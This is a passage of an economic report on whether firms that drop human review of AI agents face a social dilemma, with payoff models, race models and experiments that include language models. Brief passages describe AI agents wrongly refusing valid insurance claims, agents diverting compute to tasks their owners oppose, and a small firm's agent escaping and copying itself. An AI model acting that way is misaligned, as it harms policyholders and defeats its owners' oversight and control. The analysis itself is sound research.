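The argument depends on people finding out who caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where recommendation algorithms are also a kind of AI. After a car crash, it is relatively easy to tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm has harmed society, and researchers still disagree about it. TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

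They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. One insurer could have both kinds. If its AI agents pay the wrong person, the loss appears in its own accounts. If they refuse slightly too many claims from people in one district, each policyholder sees only one refusal, and perhaps nobody notices the pattern.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for an AI race between countries, because a country that adopts AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose dangers were local and caused a strong public backlash. They acknowledge, however, that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its own AI industry win. They treat cyberattacks on other countries as a separate problem of misuse. They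 also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover two states that are each considering drones able to kill without human confirmation.

Narayanan and Kapoor give two other exceptions. A company might be so large that a failure would do enormous damage before the company went out of business. For example, an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a vast scale. A small company's agent might also escape and copy itself. In both cases the company can lose no more than it owns, however much harm it causes.

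The largest gap in the cost argument is that it covers only failures. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to bring job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power, because people and organisations will use it to pursue their own interests. When a firm replaces its employees with agents that work as intended, nothing has failed and nobody charges the firm for the consequences. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear is of this kind.

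### When competitive choices are efficient

Both arguments have a precise counterpart in economics, the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics. It states that under certain conditions a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Where the theorem applies, competition therefore cannot trap a whole society in a social dilemma.

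The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some other possible outcome would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, what that person would get must cost more than what they have now, or they would already have bought it. What everyone else would get must cost at least as much as what they have now, because if it cost less, they could have bought it and spent the difference on something they liked even better. So the new outcome costs more in total than the present one. But firms that maximise profit already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot supply anything that costs more.

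The proof fails if people care about something that has no price. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 firms could gain 3 by removing people from its decisions, but this would reduce the influence of every firm's owners, a loss worth 0.01 to each firm's owners. One firm's choice therefore causes a total loss of 10, of which only 0.01 falls on its own owners. If the firm had to pay for the other 9.99, it would lose 7 by removing people, so it would keep them, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a harmony game. In reality nobody sells this kind of influence, so no firm has to pay for the loss it causes others.

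Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, extends the theorem to cases where AI systems act for people. The usual version assumes that people choose for themselves and that machines are only tools. When an AI delegate makes the choice, the chooser is no longer the person whose welfare is at stake. Perrier proves that the result still holds under seven conditions, which the table applies to the insurers.

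| Condition | What it would mean for the insurers |
|---|---|
| The economy has a fixed list of those whose welfare counts | Everyone knows before trading starts whether an AI agent's own welfare counts |
| Rights that affect people's autonomy have a price, an owner or legal protection | A contract or law settles whether policyholders can appeal to a person |
| Each AI delegate wants what its delegator wants, or a charge for the difference makes it choose as if it did | The agents pay the claims that the insurer would want to pay |
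| Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation | The agents don't talk people out of valid claims |
| Prices reflect quality, origin, liability and alignment | Customers can recognise careful claims handling and pay more for it |
| Everyone takes prices as given and chooses what is best for them | Neither insurer is big enough to affect premiums |
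| People always want a little more of something they can buy | Customers have a use for the money they save |

With only two insurers in the market, the condition on prices fails because each can affect what the other charges. The same is true of any industry that a few companies dominate. When a condition fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier presents the conditions as a way to diagnose problems and doesn't estimate how often they hold. In one of the paper's examples, a firm sells a cheap service while manipulating its customers' attention and preferences. In another, AI-generated certificates make fraudulent goods look authentic, so fraudulent and authentic goods sell at the same price. In both cases, supply can equal demand while people are worse off than they need to be.

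For imperfectly aligned delegates, Perrier also limits how much the delegator can lose. Let W be the true value of an option to the delegator, U the value that the agent gives it, and D = U − W the agent's error. If b is the best option and a is the one that the agent picks, then:

W(b) − W(a) ≤ D(a) − D(b)

If an agent never misjudges an option by more than 1, the delegator loses at most 2 relative to the best option, because the agent picks an option only if it rates it at least as high as the alternatives. For example, an insurer's agent might choose between repair shops worth 10 and 8. If it undervalues the better shop by 1 and overvalues the other by 1, it rates both at 9 and may pick the worse one, which costs the insurer 2. Slightly misaligned AI is therefore only slightly worse for its delegator than aligned AI. When agents delegate to further agents, the errors at each step add up,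 although they may partly cancel out. The bound does not limit how much other people lose.

### One argument without the other

Suppose the insurer's agents learn which policyholders rarely appeal, and refuse their valid claims. If the insurer wants this, the agents are aligned, and the alignment argument holds for the insurer. But if the policyholders never find out, the insurer loses nothing by refusing, so the cost argument fails. Better alignment would make matters worse, because a clumsier agent would refuse fewer of the claims the insurer can safely refuse.

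Now suppose the agents are misaligned and order thousands of pointless inspections, but the insurer bears the whole cost. The insurer then has every reason to bring back its reviewers, so its interest coincides with everyone else's even though the alignment argument has failed.

An insurer that paid for every harm its agents caused would, if those agents were aligned, delegate only where the total benefit exceeded the total cost. It would not have to share that benefit. An economy can be Pareto-efficient even if a few owners receive almost everything, so both arguments could hold for the insurers while their former employees still lose their wages and influence.

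## The payoffs that decide which game it is

An insurer that stops reviewing its agents' work can gain by operating more cheaply or by taking customers from its rival. It can lose if its agents fail, although other people may bear part of the loss. Whether two insurers face a social dilemma depends on how large these gains and losses are. The model below is this report's own illustration with invented numbers, but it resembles several published models.

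### Gains, transfers and failures

Suppose each insurer's payoff is 0 when both keep review (R = 0), so every other payoff is a gain or loss compared with mutual restraint. Five quantities determine the other payoffs.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | The real gain from full delegation, such as the reviewers' wages |
| b | Business stealing: profit that a delegating firm takes from a rival that keeps review |
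| L | The expected cost of one firm's failures to everyone, so that a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts as 10 |
| k | The internalised share: the fraction of L that the delegator bears |
| f | The fraction of the remaining cost that falls on the rival, while outsiders bear what is left |

A firm that delegates alone gains g, takes b from its rival and bears kL of its own failures:

T = g + b − kL

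The rival that kept review loses b and bears its part of the spillover:

S = −b − f(1 − k)L

If both firms delegate, neither takes business from the other on balance, but each now bears part of its own failures and part of its rival's:

P = g − kL − f(1 − k)L

The gain b drops out of P because the two transfers cancel. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) call this a Red Queen effect in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model of firms that replace workers with AI, better AI gives each firm an incentive to automate to gain market share, but shares stay the same when all firms automate equally.

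Dropping review changes a firm's payoff by g + b − kL, both when the rival keeps review (T − R) and when it doesn't (P − S). Full delegation is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if g + b is greater than kL. Both firms lose by it if P is below 0, which means that g is less than kL + f(1 − k)L. They are in a prisoner's dilemma when both conditions hold:

kL − b < g < kL + f(1 − k)L

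The width of this band is b + f(1 − k)L, which is business stealing plus the spillover onto the rival. If each firm pays for all its failures (k = 1) and takes no business from the other (b = 0), the width is zero. Each firm then delegates if g is greater than L and keeps review if g is less than L, which is also best for everyone together. This makes precise the skeptical claim that private and social interests coincide, and it requires both conditions.

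In practice, the size of k depends on courts, contracts and insurance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competing firms don't bear the full cost of AI agents they leave unchecked, and that more liability would make them check their agents more.

The quantity b is easier to misread because it measures the rival's lost profit, which may be small even if many customers switch. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) studies business stealing by firms that enter a market. A new firm counts all the profit it expects to make, including profit it takes from competitors. In one of the paper's examples, three firms would be best for society but seven enter. The problem disappears if firms sell at the cost of producing one more unit, because an existing firm then loses no profit when it loses a sale.

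### Five cases

In each case below, one firm's failures have an expected total cost of 10. A dash means f makes no difference, because the delegator bears the whole cost.

| Case | g | k | f | b | T | R | P | S | Game between the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each firm pays for its own failures | 6 | 1 | – | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | Harmony game, with restraint |
| 2. The rival bears half the cost | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
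| 3. Each firm pays, but can take customers | 6 | 1 | – | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4. The rival bears half, but the gain is large | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 | −5 | Deadlock |
| 5. Outsiders bear half the cost | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Harmony game, with full delegation |

When each firm pays for its own failures and takes no customers from the other, dropping review saves a firm 6 and costs it 10, so both firms keep review. Neither firm's payoff depends on what the other does, which produces ties that some definitions of the harmony game exclude. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) uses the strict order R > S > T > P, but *Individual perception dynamics in drunk games* (2018) requires only that T < R and S > P, both of which hold here.

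If half of the cost of a firm's failures falls on its rival, a firm that drops review saves 6 and pays 5 for its own failures, a gain of 1. But when both firms drop review, each also pays 5 for its rival's failures and ends up with −4. The model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas has the same structure, but the harm comes from lost demand instead of failures, because laid-off workers buy less from every firm. Automating a task saves a firm s but reduces the sector's sales by ℓ, and with N equal firms, that firm bears only ℓ/N of the loss. If integrating AI costs nothing extra, every firm automates when s is greater than ℓ/N, and all of them end up worse off when s is also less than ℓ. With two firms, this is the second case in the table, with s as g and ℓ as L.

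The third case has the same payoffs for a different reason. Each firm bears the full cost of its own failures but still drops review, because it hopes to take 5 from its rival. When both drop review, neither takes anything from the other. Showing that delegators always bear the full cost of their failures would refute the second case but not this one.

The two cases also need different remedies. Liability alone makes a firm keep review only if k is greater than (g + b)/L. When the rival bears half the cost, this threshold is 0.6, so making each insurer pay slightly more than 60% of the cost of its failures, up from 50%, would be enough. When the firms compete for customers, the threshold is 1.1, so an insurer would have to pay more than the harm it caused, or a regulator would have to charge it more than 1 for dropping review.

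A tax on profits would not help in either case, because it takes the same fraction of each payoff and leaves their order unchanged. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same for automation, and find that a basic income paid to everyone does not change the incentive to automate either. They favour a charge on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With two firms and a total loss of 10, the charge would be 5, the same as the spillover in the second case.

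The fourth case is not a social dilemma, because both insurers gain 2 when both delegate. A rule that forced them to restore review would remove that gain. The case is easy to mistake for a dilemma because each insurer's failures cost the other 5, each would like the other to keep review, and neither would keep it alone. A single round in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han fits the same formulas. Relative to mutual Safe play, its payoffs are T = 1.4, P = 1 and S = −0.4, which correspond to a net gain of 1 for the player who chooses Unsafe, 0.4 of business stealing and no spillover.

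In the fifth case, each insurer gains 1 by dropping review, and neither harms the other. But outsiders lose 5 from each firm's failures, so the firms together gain 2 while outsiders lose 10, a net loss of 8. Better communication between the insurers would not help, since neither wants to restore review. Policyholders would need a court, a regulator or another insurer to go to.

Society gains from delegation only if g is greater than L. When outsiders bear some of the loss, there is a range of g above the prisoner's dilemma in which both firms gain but society loses. For example, suppose L = 10, k = 0.5, f = 0.5 and b = 1. The firms keep review if g is below 4 and are in a prisoner's dilemma if it is between 4 and 7.5. Between 7.5 and 10, both firms profit at the expense of outsiders. Total gains exceed total losses only when g is above 10. These thresholds ignore any savings that the insurers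 pass on to customers, which would count in favour of delegation.

### When firms delegate too little

The effects on others considered so far are all harmful, so the firms may delegate too much but never too little. Suppose that each firm pays for its own failures (k = 1) and takes no customers, but that an insurer's agents, when they work without review, also uncover fraud rings that prey on its rival. If this is worth 5 to the rival, then with g = 6 and L = 10 the payoffs are T = −4, R = 0, P = 1 and S = 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which delegating is the cooperative choice, so both firms keep review even though each would earn 1 more if both dropped it.

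Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a similar reversal. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, they would buy more from every firm, and firms would automate too little because most of the extra sales would go to their competitors. They think laid-off workers are more likely to earn less, since workers who lost their jobs to earlier changes suffered large and lasting losses of income.

### Failures that overlap or compound

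The model cannot produce a stag hunt or a game of chicken, because dropping review changes a firm's payoff by the same amount whatever other firms do. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls this property equal gains from switching and writes it as R + P = T + S. The property does not hold if the damage depends on how many firms delegate.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of two airlines that each decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening costs 95. An airline that doesn't screen expects to lose 100 from luggage it accepts itself, and its rival expects to lose 200 from luggage transferred from that airline. If these losses added up, each airline would screen regardless of what it expected the other to do, because 95 is less than 100.

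But Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second bomb does an airline no further damage. If the rival doesn't screen, the airline may be ruined anyway, so screening its own luggage is worth only 80. Each airline loses 95 if both screen and 280 if neither does. If only one screens, it loses 295 and the other loses 100, which makes the game a stag hunt. The overlapping damage turns a harmony game into a social dilemma, even though screening would pay for itself if the other airline screened too.

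Failures can also make one another worse. In the second case in the table, suppose that when both insurers' agents fail, the backlog of disputes costs each firm another 2. Mutual delegation then gives each firm −6, which is worse than the −5 a firm gets when it alone keeps review, so the game becomes chicken.

### Partial delegation

Firms rarely choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which a is the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action and h is the basic harm from an unreviewed one. The expected cost per action is:

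c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, reviewing either everything or nothing is cheapest. If errors spread and h is less than c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed may lie in between, at a = (c − h)/(2βh). With c = 1, h = 0.3 and β = 1.5, this share is 78%, so the firm should review about a fifth of its agent's actions.

If the firm bears only half of the harm, it would stop reviewing altogether, because the formula with h = 0.15 gives a share above 100%. This raises the full cost per action only slightly, from about 0.73 at the best share to 0.75, whereas the full cost would be 1 if the firm reviewed everything. A firm can therefore delegate more than it should and still do better than it would with complete review.

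The same is true in the *AI Layoff Trap* model when each further task is harder to automate. In one illustration, automating a task saves 70% of a wage and destroys demand worth 35% of a wage. If firms could only automate everything or nothing, and integration cost nothing, they would all earn more from full automation than from none, and the game would be a deadlock. But when firms with many competitors choose how much to automate, they automate twice the share that would maximise their joint profit, so classifying the all-or-nothing choice correctly doesn't settle whether they automate too much.

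*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) adds that gains and risks may grow together. The most valuable uses of AI often require access to more data and systems, which makes a breach more damaging if the firm's access controls haven't kept up. In Choi's model, better AI can therefore lead a firm to use less of it. If breaches also harm others, there are more situations in which society would want less use as AI improves. Suppose that in the insurers' deadlock, better agents raise g from 12 to 14 but wider access raises L from 10 to 20. T is then 4 and P is −6, which turns the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma.

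### More than two players

As the number of firms rises, each firm often bears a smaller share of the cost of its own failures. Suppose one firm's failures cost 10 in total, spread equally over all firms, and dropping review gains the firm 6. A monopolist bears the full 10 and keeps review. With two firms, each bears only 5 of the cost it causes, so both drop review. With ten firms, each bears only 1, and the range of gains from dropping review that produces a prisoner's dilemma widens from 5–10 to 1–10.

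Adding firms doesn't always make the problem much worse. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, when no other airline screens, screening is worth 80 to an airline if there are two airlines and about 82 if there are ten. The value barely changes because each airline's transferred luggage is divided among more of the others.

Prices can also change what other firms' AI does. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners don't want. This raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, but each investor treats that risk as given, so firms in a single-sector economy may install too much AI. There can also be two stable outcomes, because a greater risk makes useful work less rewarding, which leads the agents to divert more capacity.

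With two sectors, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose customers need both software and devices, and device makers install more AI. Devices become plentiful, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software firms' agents then have more reason to do useful work, and in Pinter's numerical example total diversion falls. A small charge on AI raises welfare if imposed in one sector but lowers it if imposed in the other. The example is deliberately constructed, but it shows that it isn't always obvious whether a spillover is harmful or beneficial.

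### Delay and mistaken beliefs

The insurers choose once, and they know every payoff. In reality, the gains may arrive years before the losses, and a firm may be able to respond to its rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. Each firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't end this risk until safety research catches up.

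Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and v the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, the effective risk of disaster must be below (1 − v)(α − β) for racing forever to be better for both than keeping pace with safety. For instance, if α − β is 4% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, racing adds two percentage points to the yearly growth of profits, and a disaster risk above 2% a year outweighs that gain.

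The firms' choices also depend on how each expects the other to respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, either racing or restraint can be stable in a middle range, and only restraint is stable when the risk is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

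Mistakes about L can produce the same losses as a prisoner's dilemma, so the losses alone don't show that competition caused them. Suppose each insurer pays for all its own failures and takes no business from the other, but both think the failures will cost 5 when they will cost 10. Each drops review expecting to gain 1 and instead loses 4. Either firm would bring back its reviewers once it learned the true cost, whatever its rival did, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma an insurer that knew the true cost would still drop review.

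## What race models and experiments say about private risk

If firms bear all the harm from their own failures and take nothing from one another, each has reason to take the level of care that is best for all of them. A race breaks the second condition, because the winner takes what the others hoped to gain. Askell and colleagues warned that such a race could leave companies with less safety than they want. Game theorists have since calculated how much danger a careless company must face before it slows down, and have compared their predictions with the behaviour of people and AI models. Most of this work assumes that risk is private, meaning that it falls only on the company that takes it. This assumption favours the harmony view, because no company can shift the harm from its failures onto others.

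### A race for one large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers racing to dominate a field with AI. A safe developer pays a cost c for precautions, moves one step per round and finishes in W rounds. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves s steps per round, where s is greater than 1. In each round the developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize B, which they share if they tie. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that takes them half the time has a probability of p/2.

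Suppose the prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. Let 1 stand for half the prize, spread over the W rounds. The average payoffs per round are then:

- Both are safe: R = 1
- One is unsafe alone: T = 2s(1 − p)
- Both are unsafe: P = s(1 − p)
- One is safe alone: S = 0

An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets the whole prize, and gets it sooner, unless it suffers a disaster. Even then, the prize doesn't pass to the safe developer.

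Both developers do better with unsafe work if s(1 − p) is greater than 1, or equivalently if p is below 1 − 1/s. To find out what developers will do, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe play spreads if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires R + S to exceed T + P, so p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

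If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the three regions the innovation zone, the dilemma zone and the compliance zone. The last column of the table follows from the order of the four payoffs.

| Risk of disaster, p | Better for both | What spreads | Zone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation | Deadlock |
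| 0.33 to 0.67 | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Compliance | Stag hunt |

Private risk can lead these developers to take precautions, but only if a developer that never takes them would lose everything almost four times out of five. Even then, the game is not a harmony game, because a developer that expects its rival to be unsafe still does better by being unsafe too. It then has a small chance of winning half the prize, whereas it would have no chance of winning anything if it were safe.

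The result depends heavily on the assumption that a safe developer doesn't win the prize when its unsafe rival meets with disaster. If it did, then for any p above 0.67 safe work would be the better choice whatever the rival did, making the game a harmony game. Insurance is probably closer to this version, since a failed insurer's customers still need a policy from someone else.

Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone. With five developers, the lower boundary stays at 0.33, but the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that destroy some or all of a safe rival's earnings. In a short race, this changes neither boundary, since a safe developer already earns almost nothing against an unsafe one.

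The results differ if the finish is so far away that the prize hardly matters. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of detection, both developers do better with safe work if p is above 0.5. But imitation already favours developers who start safe and then copy their rival's previous move over those who always work unsafely if p is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers can therefore end up more careful than is best for their own earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking there. They measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, so the extra caution might be worth keeping if unsafe products also hurt customers.

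Copying the rival's moves doesn't help in a short race. The two insurers could keep each other careful by threatening to drop review, because losing one year's advantage did not decide the contest. In a short race, a developer that waits for its rival to make an unsafe move before responding falls behind and stays behind until the rival wins the prize.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) therefore let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. Punishing a rival also slows the safe developer. If the punishment stops the rival completely, imitation favours safety throughout the dilemma zone, even if the safe developer has to stop too. In the innovation zone, the same punishment could prevent risk-taking that would have benefited both developers.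 Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids that problem.

Han and colleagues justify the focus on private risk by saying that the dangers of AI fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone together. This groups developers with users, but harm to a user is a private risk for the developer only if the user can make the developer pay for it or takes their business elsewhere.

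### When careless work comes to light

The 2019 model also includes a second danger for unsafe developers. In each round, there is a probability d that people find out about unsafe work and refuse to use the product. The developer then earns nothing in that round, and a rival that has escaped detection takes the whole market. Leaving aside the prize and the risk of disaster, the payoffs per round for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 are:

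- T = 2.4(1 − d)
- R = 1
- P = 2(1 − d²)
- S = 0.6 + 2.4d

The next table shows how the game changes as detection becomes more likely.

| Chance of detection, d | T | R | P | S | What the two developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.60 | Both are unsafe, which pays both more (deadlock). |
| 0.3 | 1.68 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.32 | Both are unsafe, which pays both more. |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.80 | Each does best by doing the opposite of its rival. |
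| 0.65 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.16 | 2.16 | Both are safe, although unsafe work would pay both more. |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.72 | 2.52 | Both are safe, which pays both more (harmony game). |

Safe work is the better reply to an unsafe rival when d is above 0.43. When d is above 0.58, it is also the better reply to a safe rival, so each developer works safely whatever it expects the other to do. But mutual safety gives both developers a higher payoff than mutual unsafe work only when d is above 0.71.

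The gap between 0.58 and 0.71 exists because most of what a developer loses through detection goes to its rival. At d = 0.65, two safe developers serve a market worth 4 and spend a total of 2 on precautions, so together they earn 2. Two unsafe developers spend nothing on precautions and lose the market only if people detect both of them in the same round, which happens 42% of the time, so together they expect to earn 2.31. Each still prefers to be safe, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever people detect that its rival is unsafe.

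In the gap, the developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which being careful is the selfish choice. Each would earn more if they could agree to cut corners together. Business stealing rewards firms for keeping their precautions here, although elsewhere it tempts firms to drop them. Customers who value safety would prefer that the developers make no such agreement.

However, a detection rate of 58% per round is high. A lower rate could have the same effect if the consequences lasted longer. Han and colleagues find that when a detected developer also loses its market for many later rounds, this works like certain detection in a very long race. In a short race, detection changes almost nothing, since the prize at the end is worth far more than the sales a developer might lose on the way. We can't learn from a race model how often real customers and courts catch careless firms.

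### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned this model into an experiment. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each played one company in a two-company race. A Safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Both players chose at the same time and then saw each other's moves, earnings and progress.

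The round payoffs were those in the first row of the detection table. Whoever was ahead at the end also won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing every point from the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A single round is a deadlock, but the risk of a setback can make the whole race a different game. If p now stands for the maximum risk, a player who is always Unsafe can expect 121.6(1 − p) points against a rival who is always Safe, and the rival gets 5.4. The next table classifies the three groups by players' expected totals when each player is always Safe or always Unsafe. It also shows the share of Unsafe moves that people made after the first round.

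| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56.4% |

None of the groups faced a prisoner's dilemma, which would have needed a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when private risk makes mutual safety both better and stable, but not how they behave in a prisoner's dilemma, the game that worries those who see competitive delegation to AI as a social dilemma.

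The two stag hunts differ greatly in how much trust they require. If players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, a player facing a maximum risk of 60% should choose Safe only if the chance of a Safe rival was above 68%. At a maximum risk of 90%, a 3% chance would be enough. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not.

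Some of the Unsafe play was probably sensible. Against a rival who is always Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move creates only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected total from 59 to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that constant safety is not a stable outcome at any of the three risk levels once players can vary their moves. But five Unsafe moves out of nine, close to the observed rate, bring the expected total back down to 58, because the four extra moves add risk without improving the player's chance of beating a Safe rival.

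Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after the first results, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. The share of Unsafe moves was about 8 percentage points higher in this group. Risk may not explain all of that difference, since the groups played on different dates and about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The imbalance in nationality is less of a concern because nationality didn't predict people's choices. If the results are taken at face value, raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% slightly reduced Unsafe moves, and raising it further to 90% had no effect.

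### Following the rival

After the planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, with the player's own last move and position in the race held constant. Players who began with an Unsafe move also tended to make more Unsafe moves later.

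If this is right, it fits the stag hunt better than the idea that each player weighs a private danger independently. One player's carelessness can lead the other to be careless too, leaving both with an outcome they dislike. Making rivals' precautions visible could then do more good than increasing the penalty for carelessness, but only if the rivals really are careful.

Some of the apparent imitation between rivals may come from lasting differences between pairs of players. Another analysis, planned in advance to test attitudes to risk, allows each pair its own tendency towards Unsafe play. There, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives Unsafe development, is also fragile. After two Safe moves, players who were ahead were less likely to turn Unsafe,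 but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

Fernández Domingos and Han also compare the results with a simulated population that can use four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, copying the rival after a Safe start, and copying the rival after an Unsafe start. When its members reliably copy successful strategies, the simulation predicts almost constant Unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%. People's play changed far less across these levels. The simulation matches it only if players respond weakly to earnings and often switch strategy at random.

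### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues repeated the race with language models in place of people (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Copies of the same model played both companies. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compared with 56% for people. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table gives the share of Unsafe moves for the five models with published rates at each risk level, based on ten races per model at each level.

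| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

Private risk clearly made the Gemini models more cautious, but more than half of their moves were still Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90%. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level, even 10%, where mutual Unsafe play has a slightly higher payoff. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, playing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. Two players would behave this way if each could count on the other to choose the outcome better for both. Copies of one model may find it easier to count on each other than the different AI systems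 of two rival firms would.

The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. When they gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each move, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%. They describe all their results as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tried.

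Instructions often had a larger effect than the danger itself. Pham and colleagues told some models how the executive in charge of the company felt about risk, using a six-step scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). A firm may therefore be able to make its AI agents bold or careful with a one-sentence instruction. If so, the agents' caution depends on how well the firm understands what it could lose.

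### From the race to the insurers

The human experiment is evidence against a strong form of the harmony view, in which people take care simply because they would bear the losses from carelessness. Participants bore all of these losses themselves, yet they were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. However, the stakes were small. The prize was worth £2, and a setback wiped out about £2.40 even for someone who had been Unsafe in every round. A company facing bankruptcy would presumably think harder and could pay analysts to calculate the risk, though its managers might be risking the shareholders' money rather than their own.

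The participants were also playing companies that race to develop AI, not companies that delegate work to it. An insurer usually has less to gain from being first than a company racing for one large prize, so a smaller private risk should be enough to keep it careful.

Only winners could suffer setbacks in the game, so a player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the higher payoff at no risk. An insurer whose unreviewed agents pay false claims, however, loses that money whether or not it leads the market. Delegators who fall behind therefore have more reason to be careful than the losing players had, unless they are so close to bankruptcy that they have nothing left to lose.

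## Who pays when a delegated system fails

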